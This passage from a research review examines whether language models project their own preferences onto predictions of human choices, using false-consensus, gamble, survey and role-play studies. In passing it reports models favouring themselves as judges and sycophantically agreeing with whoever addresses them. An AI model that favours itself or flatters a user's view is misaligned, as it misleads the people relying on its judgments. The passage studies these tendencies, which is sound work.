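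Projection pulls both predictions toward the predictor's own position and shrinks the difference between the groups from 2 points to 1.4. Stereotyping exaggerates the difference, and the false theory makes both predictions too low by the same amount. The last two errors don't depend on what the predictor prefers.

Compression alone isn't evidence of projection. When a predictor has unreliable evidence about a group, the most accurate prediction usually lies closer to the general average than the evidence suggests, since some of what makes the group look unusual is chance. This effect, called *regression to the mean*, compresses the difference in the table exactly as much as projection does. People can also make overly moderate estimates when their own preferences are irrelevant, as Krueger and Clement's students did with the chips.

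Regression pulls predictions toward the population average, while projection pulls them toward the predictor's own position. A predictor whose own position was 5 would give the same answers either way, so a test needs predictors who are far from the average. Even then, one predictor may not be enough, because the cautious predictor's answers (3.4 and 4.8) are close to those of the false theory (3.0 and 5.0), and small measurement errors could hide the difference. The bold predictor's answers are 2.1 points higher than the cautious predictor's for both groups, which the false theory can't explain if both predictors hold it.

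Errors can also offset one another. A cautious predictor who holds the stereotype in the table and gives herself a weight of 0.3 would predict 2.7 and 5.5. Her estimate for start-up employees is off by half a point, because the stereotype raises it by 1 point and projecting her own caution lowers it by 1.5. If she stopped projecting altogether, she would predict 7 and be off by a full point.

Comparing a cautious predictor with a bold one shows how preferences affect predictions only if both have the same beliefs about people, and two language models may not. Training on a lot of prudent financial advice could make an Assistant cautious and also teach the model that savers are cautious. Its preferences and predictions would then agree even if neither influenced the other. Krueger and Clement noted that most research on the false consensus effect has a similar weakness, because it only correlates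 people's answers with their estimates of how others would answer. The correlation could also arise because people adopt whatever they think is common.

They took their sandwich-board experiment as tentative evidence that other people's choices did not influence the students' own. Of the students who first heard that 20 participants had agreed, 43% said they would wear the board, compared with 31% of those who decided before hearing it. This difference fell just short of statistical significance, so the result only weakly supports their claim. Krueger and Clement recommended experiments that change people's own positions and then measure their estimates again. This is difficult with people, but researchers can retrain a language model and compare its predictions before and after.

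## Whether models' predictions lean toward their own answers

Several of Ross and colleagues' experiments are easy to give to a language model because they need only a short story and two questions. *People will agree what I think* (Choi, Hong and Kim, 2024) used four of the stories to test GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Llama 2 70B and Mixtral 8x7B. In the supermarket story, a student can sign a release or refuse. In the second, a class votes on whether to write term papers alone or in groups of three that share a grade. In the third, a driver can pay or contest a speeding ticket that has a mistake on it. The fourth involves a vote for or against a proposal about space research.

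The models answered as 40 invented students, ten for each combination of gender and background (Korean or European American). Ross's participants had made their own choices, so the researchers could compare the estimates of people who chose different options. The models' students rarely chose differently from one another. When GPT-4 chose freely, all 40 of its students wrote alone, signed the release and contested the ticket. They split only on the vote on space research, with 9 for and 31 against. Choi and colleagues therefore told each student which option he or she had chosen, once for each option, and asked what percentage of typical people would agree.

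The table gives the average estimate of how many people would take the first option (writing alone, signing, paying, voting for). The left figure in each cell comes from students who were told they had taken that option, and the right figure from students who were told they had taken the other.

| | Term paper | Supermarket | Ticket | Space research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 60.0 / 59.7 | 60.3 / 52.0 | 62.5 / 60.0 | 60.0 / 40.0 |
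| Claude 3 Opus | 60.0 / 40.0 | 61.0 / 35.5 | 70.0 / 70.0 | 60.0 / 50.9 |
| Llama 2 70B | 60.3 / 49.0 | 70.0 / 69.0 | 70.0 / 70.0 | 61.3 / 43.5 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 60.9 / 60.0 | 76.3 / 35.8 | 65.8 / 56.5 | 42.9 / 39.6 |

The gap between the two figures ranged from 0 to 40.5 percentage points. Ross's own students had a gap of 19 points in the supermarket story. The models' gap was statistically significant in 12 of the 16 cases, but this means little because their randomness was set to zero, so the 40 simulated students often gave identical answers. Even Llama's one-point gap was significant.

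The gap also depended on who the student was supposed to be. In the supermarket story, GPT-4's gap was 15.5 points for Korean students and 1 point for American ones. Gender made a significant difference in only 2 of 16 tests.

By Dawes's argument, a 33-point gap would be reasonable for students who knew nothing but their own choice. Only Mixtral's supermarket gap is larger than that, but the models have a good deal of information about people, so their gaps should be much smaller.

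The main limitation is that the researchers assigned the models' choices. The experiment measures how much an assigned answer shifts a model's estimate, but the answer the model would choose itself may not shift it at all. The ticket story suggests that a model's estimate can differ from its own choice. When they could choose freely, GPT-4, Claude and Mixtral contested the ticket every time, yet they estimated that most people would pay, whichever choice they had been assigned.

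### How the prompt changed the effect

In a second study, Choi and colleagues gave the models an argument before asking for the estimate. The argument supported the assigned choice, opposed it, or was unrelated to the story. The table shows the gap in the supermarket story, in percentage points.

| | No argument | Supporting | Opposing | Irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 8.3 | 20.0 | −9.5 | 19.5 |
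| Claude 3 Opus | 25.5 | 29.0 | −29.5 | 27.7 |
| Llama 2 70B | 1.0 | 20.0 | −3.3 | 37.0 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 40.5 | 47.9 | −33.0 | 40.0 |

A single opposing argument reversed the gap in all four models, so that students who had supposedly signed thought signing was less common than the other students did. In the space story, an opposing argument removed the gap for GPT-4 and Claude and reversed it for Llama. Choi and colleagues conclude that irrelevant arguments can also weaken the effect, but in the supermarket story such arguments strengthened it considerably for GPT-4 and Llama.

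Asking the models to reason before estimating reduced the gap in six of the eight combinations of model and story that the researchers report in full. GPT-4's gap in the space story fell from 20 points to 0.3. When the models also had to reconsider their reasoning, the gap kept shrinking only for Claude. It usually grew again for the other models, and Mixtral's gap in the supermarket story rose from 14.6 points to 46.6.

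One sentence of argument can reverse the effect, so it is probably not a deep feature of how these models predict people's preferences. All four models date from 2023 or 2024, and nobody seems to have repeated the experiment on newer ones.

### Asking about the same statement twice

A more direct approach is to ask a model for both its own answer and its prediction of other people's. Nguyen, Watts and Whiting (2025) did this in *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models*. They asked 35 models whether they agreed with each of 4,407 statements, such as "An accountant is good at mathematics and logic", and whether most other people would. They then compared the models' answers with those of 2,046 people, who had each rated 50 of the statements.

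On average, the models' own answers differed from their predictions of what most people would answer only about 10% of the time, mostly for aphorisms. For example, Claude 3 Opus disagreed that "Eighty percent of success is showing up" but correctly predicted that most people would agree, as 12 of the 21 people who rated the statement did.

Since most people agree about common sense, even an unbiased model's own answer should usually match its prediction of the majority's answer. The informative statements are those on which the model disagrees with the majority. Suppose a model's own answers match the human majority's on 80% of statements, its predictions of the majority are right on 80%, and the two differ on 10%. (GPT-4's score, which combines the first two figures, was 80.6%.) Whenever the two differ, exactly one matches the majority, so only the model's own answer is right on 5% of statements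 and only its prediction is right on another 5%. Both are right on 75% and both are wrong on 15%.

This model would be in the minority on 20% of statements, and on three-quarters of those it would wrongly predict that most people shared its view. When it was in the majority, it would be wrong on only one statement in 16.

That looks like a strong false consensus effect, though a model that misunderstood a statement would also get both answers wrong. The format may also contribute. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, found that turning questions into a yes/no format significantly changed models' answers in English, German and Polish. If the format favours one of the two words, a model's answers to the two questions will agree more often, whatever the model prefers.

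### Predicting that people are too rational

Models also mispredict people in ways that resemble how the models themselves decide. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, used records of people's choices between gambles in 9,831 problems. They asked models to predict what a participant would choose and, in a separate task, what "you" would choose.

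They compared the answers with a simple rule of rational choice, which is to take the gamble with the higher expected value. Expected value is the sum of the payoffs, each multiplied by its probability. A 40% chance of $20 has an expected value of $8, so someone following the rule would choose it over a certain $7, though many people would take the $7.

When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions of people's choices correlated with this rule at 0.94, while their actual choices correlated with it at only 0.48. GPT-4o's answers when asked about "you" correlated with the rule at 0.90, so it predicted that people would choose much as it did.

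Projection would produce this result, but so would a false theory of people. Liu and colleagues suggest that models may learn a mistaken picture of human behaviour from books and articles, because editors remove errors in reasoning before publication. Models could also have learned to assume that people are rational from people, who assume this about each other. In another of the study's experiments, models were given someone's choices of sweets or electric shocks and judged how strongly each choice indicated a liking for one item. GPT-4o's ranking of 47 choices of sweets had a correlation of 0.97 with people's ranking.

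The answers for "you" aren't a clean measure of GPT-4o's own disposition either, since the researchers intended them to simulate participants. GPT-4o also predicted less rational choices for monkeys, and those predictions happened to be closer to what people do. A model that always projected its own way of deciding wouldn't predict differently for monkeys, but one that projected less onto creatures unlike itself might.

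Without step-by-step reasoning, the correlation between GPT-4o's predictions and the rule fell from 0.94 to 0.28. Reasoning also seems to make models' own choices more rational. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) reports that reasoning models follow the axioms of rational choice more closely than other models do. One possible explanation for both results is that a model that has just calculated two expected values is very likely to choose the option with the larger one, whether it is answering for itself or predicting someone else's choice. In that case, the model would be carrying its method of deciding over into its predictions, but not necessarily its tastes.

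### How rational the models are themselves

Projection can explain the error only if the models' own choices are fairly rational. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared five models with 360 people on three psychological tests. In one, players repeatedly drew cards from four decks and had to learn which decks paid best in the long run. All five models did better than people, and four came close to the best known strategies.

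In another test, a coin was hidden in one of ten boxes, some red and some blue. Players could see how many boxes were each colour, and bet part of their points on which colour hid the coin. OpenAI's o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 bet about 90% of their points whether the odds were good or poor. Claude 3.5 Sonnet bet more than 60%, GPT-4o generally less than 50%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro typically less than 30%. Gemini scored worse than people. People bet little when the odds were close to even and much more as the odds improved.

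These differences could be used to test whether models project their own preferences onto people. If they do, o4-mini should predict that people will bet boldly, and Gemini that they will bet cautiously. If the models instead share a false theory that everyone maximises expected value, their predictions should be alike. Li and colleagues measured how the models bet, but not how the same models predict people will bet.

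Some results don't fit the idea that models simply project their own rationality. The twelve models Buchanan and Foster tested all chose cautious portfolios. If models project their own choices, they should predict that people will be cautious too, but the models in Liu and colleagues' study overestimated how closely people follow expected value. The comparison is loose because Buchanan and Foster didn't let the models reason before choosing. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) found that more advanced models respond more like people do on tasks about preferences, though they often respond rationally on tasks about beliefs. If models project, more advanced ones should therefore predict tastes better, at least those of typical people.

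*Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) covers experiments in which models played people who forecast demand for a product. Its general finding is that the simulated people were more rational than real ones, but here they seem simply to have responded less to new sales figures. Forecasters were scored from 0 (no response to the latest sales figure) to 1 (a complete response). When demand was stable, the ideal score was 0 and people averaged 0.59. When demand was unstable, the ideal was 0.94 and people averaged 0.89. The models responded less than people in both cases, which brought them closer to the ideal when demand was stable but took them further from it when demand was unstable.

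A similar question arises in games where players have to guess each other's reasoning. Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues (2025), in *Strategizing with AI*, had five models play a game in which everyone picks a number from 0 to 100. In one version, the winner is whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average. Someone who expects an average of 50 should pick about 33. Someone who expects the others to pick 33 should pick about 22, and repeating this reasoning leads toward 0.

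Apart from a small Llama model, the models generally picked lower numbers than people had in the same situations. They also adapted to their opponents, so they weren't assuming that everyone reasons alike. HSE University's *AI Overestimates How Smart People Are, According to HSE Economists* reports that models often lose by playing "too smart". But the prompt told each model that its opponents had the same skills, knowledge and intelligence as it did, so a model that assumed they could reason as far as it could was partly following instructions.

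### Simulated tastes in design, travel and shopping

Gambles and games often have a rational answer, which a model may predict either because it would choose that answer itself or because it expects people to be rational. Questions of taste mostly have no such answer, which should make a model's own preferences easier to see. *Distorted Perspectives of LLM-Simulated Preferences* (Kuric, Demcak and Krajcovic, 2026) collected 29 tests in which organisations had asked people which of several designs they preferred, such as two layouts for an app. The tests contained 78 choices and had 2,073 participants. The researchers showed GPT-4.1 the same images, described the audience, and had the model answer as members of that audience.

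The simulated and real audiences had the same favourite in 53% of the choices, and their votes were distributed significantly differently in 44%. With the newer GPT-5.2, the figures were 65% and 38%, but the improvement could have been due to chance. The researchers compared simulated participants with real ones, so their results don't show whether the model itself preferred the designs it wrongly predicted would win, though the model's taste for a certain kind of layout might explain some of the errors.

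In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, Huang, Diggans and colleagues (2026) described a traveller's age and education to nine open-weight models and asked how likely the traveller was to choose each of 300 American airports as a destination. They asked similar questions about restaurants and products. When they repeated a question, the options each model rated most likely settled quickly, but these options differed between models. Two sizes of Llama named the same five most likely destinations less than 13% of the time.

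The researchers measured the disagreement with Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical. The divergence between different sizes of Llama ranged from 0.36 to 0.50. Changing the prompt, for example by describing a different traveller, moved a model's answers less, by 0.13 to 0.33. Predictions therefore depended more on which model made them than on how the researchers described the traveller.

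Projection would have this effect if the models had different tastes in destinations. But gaps in what each model knows about travel would also have it, and small models probably have more such gaps. Huang and colleagues' results show differences between models, which the test described below requires.

### Favouring oneself and seeing from one's own position

Some research on "self-preference" measures how much models favour themselves, not how they predict other people's preferences. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) reports 72 experiments, with about 41,000 queries, in which eight widely used models strongly favoured themselves. When the researchers gave a model a false identity, it favoured the model it had been told it was. A model that favours itself could still correctly predict that a user would prefer a competitor.

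The phrase "lean toward their own answers" also describes models that judge pieces of writing and prefer their own. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) argues that studies have exaggerated this bias. A judge may pick its own answer because that answer is better. If the question is too hard for it, the judge may not be able to tell which answer is better and may pick its own at random. When the researchers accounted for this uncertainty, the apparent bias dropped substantially.

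Research on vision models uses "egocentric" for a different kind of error. If a photograph shows a cup on a table and a woman sitting on the far side, a model may say the cup is on her left because it is on the left of the picture. The model has answered from the camera's position instead of hers. It can make this mistake without having any preferences, and correcting it requires working out the geometry of the scene rather than knowing what she likes.

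### Other reasons for predictions to match preferences

Even when a model's prediction leans toward its own preference, that preference may not be the cause. In *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, Wang (2026) makes the same point about accounts of human choices. An account can predict what people choose without identifying why, so researchers need evidence that would differ if a rival account were true.

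One rival explanation is skewed training text, which could give a model both a preference and a matching false belief about people. Models learn from much the same text, so if this explanation is right, they should make similar errors on the same question even when their own preferences differ.

A model may also have learned its preference from text about people. Yechiam and Tarabeih argue that even scientific papers describing a human bias could strengthen that bias in models.

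Models may also produce too little variety. Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, gave groups of agents the starting answers of members of 100 human groups and had them discuss the same logic puzzle. In comparisons that counted participation similarly for both, the agents reached full agreement 34 to 44 percentage points more often than people did. This makes a popular option look even more popular, but favours the model's own choice only when that choice is already the common one.

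It also isn't universal. Kuric and colleagues' simulated participants generally spread their votes more evenly than real participants did, although in a few cases the real participants split evenly and the simulated ones all voted the same way.

Models may also give whatever answer sounds respectable, both when answering for themselves and when predicting other people's answers. Choi and colleagues suspect that this affected the ticket story, because a model trained to avoid unlawful behaviour might hesitate to say that most drivers would contest a fine. But that doesn't explain why three of the models always contested the fine themselves. Questions about colours or holiday destinations would mostly avoid the problem, since no answer is more respectable than another.

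Finally, a model may agree with whoever is asking, which could account for much of what Choi and colleagues found. Their prompts stated a choice, and a model inclined to agree would say that the choice was popular. Such a model would also go along with an opposing argument, which would explain why one reversed the effect. A test of projection should therefore leave out the user's opinion or vary it separately from the model's.

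### Comparing models that have different preferences

Researchers can rule out most of these explanations by having several models with different preferences predict the same people's preferences. They would first measure each model's preferences in separate conversations that don't mention the people, so that the model can't adopt theirs. They would then check whether each model's errors lean toward its own preferences more than toward the other models' preferences.

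Suppose two models predict what percentage of a group would choose a risky fund over a safe one, and what percentage would choose a longer holiday over higher pay. A model's own preference is the percentage of the time it picks the risky fund, or the longer holiday, when it makes the choice itself.

| | Risky fund | Longer holiday |
|---|---|---|
| True share | 40 | 50 |
| Model A's own preference | 20 | 80 |
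| Model B's own preference | 70 | 30 |
| Model A's prediction | 40 | 60 |
| Model B's prediction | 50 | 50 |

Model A likes the fund 50 points less than Model B does, and its prediction for the fund is 10 points lower. It likes the holiday 50 points more, and its prediction for the holiday is 10 points higher. Both comparisons imply that each model gives its own preference a weight of 0.2. If the models differed only in their own preferences but relied solely on a shared mistaken belief about the group, their predictions would have been the same. If Model B tended to guess high regardless of its preferences, it would have predicted more for both questions.

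Model A's prediction about the fund is exactly right even though the model projects. From their other evidence alone, both models in this example would put the share at 45%, which is 5 points too high, and Model A's dislike of the fund happens to cancel that error. Checking one model's accuracy on one question would not have revealed the projection.

With more models and questions, researchers could fit

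$$p_{iq}=a_i+c_q+\lambda s_{iq}+\varepsilon_{iq}$$

where $p_{iq}$ is model $i$'s prediction for question $q$ and $s_{iq}$ is its own preference. The term $a_i$ allows for a model that guesses high or low in general, and $c_q$ allows for anything that affects all the models' predictions on a question. What remains is noise, $\varepsilon_{iq}$. If the models don't project, $\lambda$ should be close to zero. If they do, it estimates the average weight they give their own preferences.

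The true shares don't appear in this equation. Subtracting them from the predictions would change only $c_q$, because they are the same for all the models. Researchers could therefore detect projection without surveying the people concerned, and would need a survey only to find out whether projection made the predictions worse. As a check, they could refit the equation with the models' preferences swapped. If Model A's predictions followed Model B's preferences as closely as its own, the original result wouldn't be evidence of projection.

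The method would underestimate $\lambda$ if preferences were measured imprecisely, and related models might provide too few independent cases. It also can't rule out that the models have different beliefs about people, with each model's beliefs matching its own preferences.

Choi and colleagues recorded what the models chose when free to do so, which makes a crude version of the test possible. Averaging the two estimates in each cell of the first table roughly cancels the effect of the assigned choice. In the supermarket story, GPT-4 and Claude always signed, while Llama and Mixtral always refused. The models that signed estimated on average that 52% of people would sign, compared with 63% for the models that refused, which is the opposite of projection.

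In the other two stories on which the models clearly differed, their predictions did lean toward their own answers. Claude was the only model that mostly voted for the space proposal, and it estimated support at 55%, while the others averaged 48%. Llama's students paid the ticket half the time and the other models' students never did, and Llama's estimate of how many people would pay was about 6 points above the others' average. These differences are small and come from only four models, which were playing students at the time. Answers like those Nguyen and colleagues collected from 35 models on thousands of statements would give a much better test. For each statement, a researcher could check whether the models that agreed with it were more likely than the others to predict that most people would agree.

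## Whether role-play and forecasting draw on the model's dispositions differently

Choi and colleagues had models play students and estimate what other people would do, whereas Nguyen and colleagues asked models directly what most people would say. The wording may matter, because a model could rely on its own preferences in one kind of task and not in another.

Suppose a researcher wants to know which of the two funds retired teachers would choose. With *emulation*, she tells a model that it is a retired teacher, has it choose a fund many times, and counts the answers. With *estimation*, she asks the model what percentage of retired teachers would choose each fund. In a third case, a retired teacher mentions her job and asks the model which fund it prefers. She hasn't asked for a prediction, but the model may adapt its answer to what it expects her to like.

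The simulation account implies that a model's own preferences should carry over most in role-play. To answer as a teacher deciding what to do with her savings, the model has to make the choice itself. It may well use the same mechanism that produces the Assistant's choices, and some of the Assistant's caution could remain in the inputs to that mechanism. A model forecasting the percentage of teachers who would choose an option can rely on what it has read about teachers and their savings. It might still simulate a few teachers' choices, so role-play and forecasting probably differ only in degree.

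### Base models emulate, post-trained models estimate

*Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) compared role-play and forecasting in three pairs of models, each made up of a base model and a post-trained one. The study used 59 four-option questions about the economy that the Pew Research Center asked Americans in September 2019. The models had to reproduce the answers of the public as a whole and of six groups: Democrats, Republicans, very liberal people, very conservative people, Protestants and upper-income people.

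For emulation, a base model continued an interview in which the participant had just said, for example, "I am a Democrat". A post-trained model was instructed to answer as a person with that attribute would. Each model gave 100 free-form answers to each question, and another model matched them to the survey's options, agreeing with a human annotator on 74% of a sample. For estimation, the models gave a percentage for each option.

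The researchers measured error as total variation distance, the share of answers that would have to change for the model's distribution to match the real one. If people split 50/30/15/5 across the four options and a model's answers split 70/20/5/5, the distance is 0.20. The table shows the average over the seven conditions.

| | Emulation, base | Emulation, post-trained | Estimation, base | Estimation, post-trained |
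|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 0.263 | 0.458 | 0.236 | 0.213 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.248 | 0.372 | 0.278 | 0.285 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.274 | 0.427 | 0.223 | 0.185 |

Giving every option 25% would produce an error of 0.271. Claude Opus 4.6, which took part only in estimation, had an error of 0.142.

The base models emulated better in all three pairs, and the post-trained models estimated better in two, with the small Olmo models about equal. But when emulating, the base models beat a uniform guess in only 11 of 21 comparisons on this measure. They beat it in 20 of 21 on a second measure, Wasserstein distance, which penalises an answer less if it is next to the right option. On the first measure, the post-trained models did worse than a uniform guess when emulating people, though two of them did better than it when estimating the same people's answers.

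### A character playing a character

Grief-Albert and colleagues suggest that post-trained models may emulate respondents badly because of *second-order simulation*. Following the persona selection model, they propose that the model simulates the Assistant, which in turn plays the respondent, such as a Republican or a Protestant. The same character would then be playing every respondent, which would make the respondents more alike. Estimation wouldn't suffer, because a helpful assistant answers a factual question with whatever it knows.

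They also give a simpler explanation, in which post-training reduces the variety of a model's output and no character within a character is involved. Variety certainly fell, since the post-trained models' answers to a question shared 8 to 14 times as many two-word phrases as the base models' answers did, even though the researchers had set those models to sample more randomly than usual.

Earlier work shows that models can have information about a distribution and still fail to reproduce it. Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, told models how likely a biased coin was to land heads and asked them to simulate a flip. The probabilities the models assigned to "heads" and "tails" were far from those in the prompt. The models came much closer when they wrote out 30 flips in a row or stated the percentages. The Assistant presumably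 doesn't prefer heads or tails, so a preference is unlikely to have caused the error.

The same thing happened with surveys. Meister and colleagues tested how well five models from 2023 and 2024 could predict people's political opinions, values around the world, and which books people would read. GPT-4's error was 0.229 when it stated percentages, 0.278 when it wrote out 30 answers, and 0.550 when the researchers used its next-token probabilities. A uniform guess had an error of 0.363. Writing out answers instead of stating percentages raised the error by anywhere from 9% for GPT-3.5 to 44% for Claude 3 Opus. Some of that increase is unavoidable, since even 30 answers drawn at random from the true distribution would have an average error of 0.115.

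A model that is worse at emulating a group than at estimating how the group answers may just be bad at sampling, rather than influenced by the Assistant's preferences. These two explanations predict different errors. If the Assistant's preferences influence the characters it plays, its answers for every group should lean toward the Assistant's own, whereas if the model has only lost variety, it should give each group's most common answers too often.

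In Grief-Albert and colleagues' results, all three post-trained models emulated very conservative people worse than very liberal people, which fits both second-order simulation and the loss of variety. Qwen's errors were 0.597 for very conservative people and 0.400 for very liberal people, while its base model's were almost equal, at 0.284 and 0.273. An Assistant with left-leaning economic views would produce this gap if it projected them onto the people it emulated. But very liberal Americans also agree with one another more on these questions. A uniform guess is off by 0.343 for them and by 0.235 for very conservative people. A model that repeats each group's typical answer will therefore do better with very liberal people, even if it doesn't project any views of its own.

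To choose between these explanations, a researcher would need the post-trained models' own answers to the 59 questions, and could then check whether the models' emulated answers lean toward their own.

### What doubled the differences between groups

Grief-Albert and colleagues also measured how far apart the six groups were, both in the survey and in the models' emulations. The base models compressed these differences to about 70% of their real size, and the post-trained models roughly doubled them.

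Either projection or limited evidence could shrink differences in this way, but a base model has no Assistant persona whose position it could project. Only one line of an interview distinguished a Democrat from a Republican, so the simulated participants may have stayed close to the average participant.

The doubling is the more informative result because most commercial models are post-trained. It looks like stereotyping rather than projection, which would have shrunk the differences between groups. Some projection could still be present, since a model that tripled the differences and then gave its own position a weight of one-third would also double them.

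Meister and colleagues found a stereotype of this kind when they had models answer as Democrats. The simulated Democrats had a 13% chance of saying they were very unlikely to read a given book, compared with 33% for real Democrats. They had a 25% chance of saying they were very likely to read it, compared with 12% for real Democrats. The models also portrayed Democrats as keener readers than Republicans, whereas an Assistant projecting its own love of books would presumably have portrayed both parties as keen readers.

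Loss of variety in a model's answers could also nearly double the differences between groups, even if the model has accurate beliefs about each group. Suppose 60% of Republicans and 40% of Democrats agree with a statement, and post-training makes common answers more common, in effect squaring each probability and rescaling the results to add up to 1. Simulated Republicans would then agree 69% of the time and simulated Democrats 31%, widening the gap from 20 points to 38.

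The same process has the opposite effect on lopsided questions. If 90% of Republicans and 80% of Democrats agree, the model's figures are 99% and 94%, so the gap shrinks from 10 points to 5. A stereotype that Republicans agree more than Democrats should widen the gap on both lopsided and evenly split questions. Separating the two kinds of question would therefore help to distinguish stereotyping from lost variety, but Grief-Albert and colleagues report a single average ratio per model.

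They also tested whether the models put the right groups far apart, by correlating the models' distances between the 15 pairs of groups with the real distances. The correlations were 0.61 to 0.75 for the base models and 0.35 to 0.59 for the post-trained ones. The larger Olmo models had nearly the same correlation before and after post-training (0.61 and 0.59), so the evidence that post-training damages this structure comes mostly from the other two pairs of models.

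The prompts may account for some of the contrast between base and post-trained models. A model asked 100 times how a Republican would respond could reasonably give the typical Republican view every time. The base models instead received an interview format, which doesn't call for a typical answer and seems to help post-trained models too. Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, gave five post-trained models the same demographic information in three formats: "You are" a certain person, "Think of" such a person, and a short interview. The interview led to fewer stereotypes and to survey answers closer to those of real people. Conveying the person's background through a name such as "Ms. Garcia" also helped. If Grief-Albert and colleagues had also interviewed their post-trained models, the gap might have been smaller.

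### Three ways to ask about a country

Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026) compared all three kinds of request in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML. They gave four models (GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B) 101 questions from the World Values Survey, which covers subjects such as religion, work, gender roles and trust in government. They asked about 13 countries, each in a language the survey used there.

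In three conditions, a short sentence naming a country came before each question. For Kenya, the sentences were "I am from Kenya", "Answer as if you are from Kenya" and "How do you think someone from Kenya would answer?" A fourth condition named no country. One answer for every combination of question, country, condition and model gave 21,008 responses.

The researchers treated each model's answer in English, with no country mentioned, as the model's own opinion. They then measured how far the other prompts moved its answers from that opinion (the shift) and how much closer the answers came to those of real people in the country (the gain). Both measures range from 0 to 1.

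| Shift / gain | User's country | Role-play | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.166 / 0.007 | 0.193 / 0.031 | 0.261 / 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.150 / 0.018 | 0.192 / 0.019 | 0.209 / 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.168 / 0.038 | 0.216 / 0.059 | 0.238 / 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.169 / −0.007 | 0.216 / 0.020 | 0.255 / 0.034 |

All four models stayed closest to their own opinions when the user mentioned her country, moved further in role-play, and moved furthest when forecasting. The simulation account predicts this order for role-play and forecasting. Forecasting also matched real answers best for every model except Claude, which improved by almost the same amount in all three conditions. Forecasting was more accurate than role-play in all 13 countries for GPT-5.4 and Gemini, in 11 for Qwen and in 7 for Claude. Gemini's figures are less certain because it gave a usable answer to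 only 79% of the forecasting questions.

The small shift in the first column isn't necessarily an error. A user who says "I am from Kenya" and asks whether most people can be trusted may want the model's own opinion, which the model would have no reason to change.

In every condition, the prompt ended with an instruction to choose the option that "best matches your view" if unsure. In a forecast, this instruction conflicts with the question about someone else's view, and it may have pulled the answers toward the model's own opinion. Without it, forecasting might have had a larger advantage over role-play.

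Projection alone can't explain the role-play errors. If a model had accurate information about Kenyans' opinions and erred only by staying too close to its own, any move away from its own answer would bring it closer to the truth by the same amount. In role-play, GPT-5.4's answers moved by 0.193 but came only 0.031 closer. This is partly because the researchers compared single answers with the spread of a whole population. If people split evenly between two neighbouring options, moving from one to the other brings the answer no closer. But part of the shortfall must arise because the model gets countries' views wrong or exaggerates them.

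Such beliefs seem to explain the shifts that went the wrong way. Qwen's forecasts for Great Britain, Canada and the United States were less accurate than its own opinions would have been as predictions, with gains of −0.020, −0.030 and −0.012. About a quarter of its answers for these countries improved and about 40% got worse, mostly on trust, democracy and corruption.

All the models did best where a country differs from their default in a well-known way, as Jordan and Egypt do on religion. They had more trouble predicting trust in institutions. GPT-5.4 forecast far more trust for India than Indians report, and it failed to predict the unusually high trust that people report in China. These mistakes look like gaps in the model's understanding of each country. A pull toward GPT-5.4's own opinion would explain the overestimate for India only if GPT-5.4 was itself unusually trusting.

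### Taking the role away

Surveys show how far a model's answers are from a group's, but not what the model would have answered without the role. Zhang, Xu and colleagues measured this in fiction in *ANIMASK* (2026). They stopped 40 stories partway through and had six recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, play the characters from there. At every important decision, the same model also acted with only the character's name, location and factual memories, without the personality and goals. A judge model rated each action on a five-step scale, from giving way to crossing a line by means such as force or deception, and decided which steps suited the character.

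In about three-quarters of 2,824 decisions, the model's default action, the one it chose without being given the personality, already suited the character, so most of the apparent success of role-play didn't depend on the role. When the default action conflicted with the character's personality, five of the models followed the personality 54% to 68% of the time, and Gemini 3.7 Flash did so 36% of the time. In 6% to 11% of all decisions, depending on the model, the role-played action didn't suit the character and was as forceful as the default.

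The models' defaults were too timid for the character at one decision in six and too forceful at one in ten. They were most often too cautious when a character had reason to cross a line, holding back 20% of the time. The character Isolde puts her own supremacy above any moral restraint. The model playing her affirmed this whenever the researchers interviewed her during the story, but then made a cautious choice where her personality called for a forceful one. It made the same choice when it was not given her personality.

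This is fairly direct evidence that a model's dispositions carry over into role-play. It also resembles Meister and colleagues' result, since the model could describe Isolde better than it could act as her. But an action can match the model's default without being caused by it. The model is given the same situation with and without the personality, and if the situation makes force look unwise, it may avoid force both times for that reason. There is also no fact about what Isolde would really do, only the judge model's reading of her character.

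In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, Chen, Chen and Li (2026) compared models' answers with real outcomes from the Reddit forum ChangeMyView, where people post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and mark the replies that change their minds. They gave eight models 3,016 pairs of replies, each containing one that had changed the poster's mind and one that hadn't. In one condition, the model played the poster and said whether the reply had changed its view. In the other, it predicted as an observer whether the reply would change the poster's view.

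When role-playing the poster, four models gave in too often, three held out too often, and one was balanced. As observers, all eight held out too often. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite changed most between the two roles. In role-play, it wrongly gave in on 37.6% of replies and wrongly held out on 8.0%, compared with 8.6% and 38.2% as an observer.

Chen and colleagues attribute the change to assistants' well-known tendency to agree with whoever addresses them, since the model faces the argument directly only in role-play. This fits the simulation account, on which a habit of the Assistant should affect the choices of a character it plays but mostly disappear when the model forecasts. The models' disagreement in role-play also supports that account, because their habits probably differ more than their knowledge of Reddit does.

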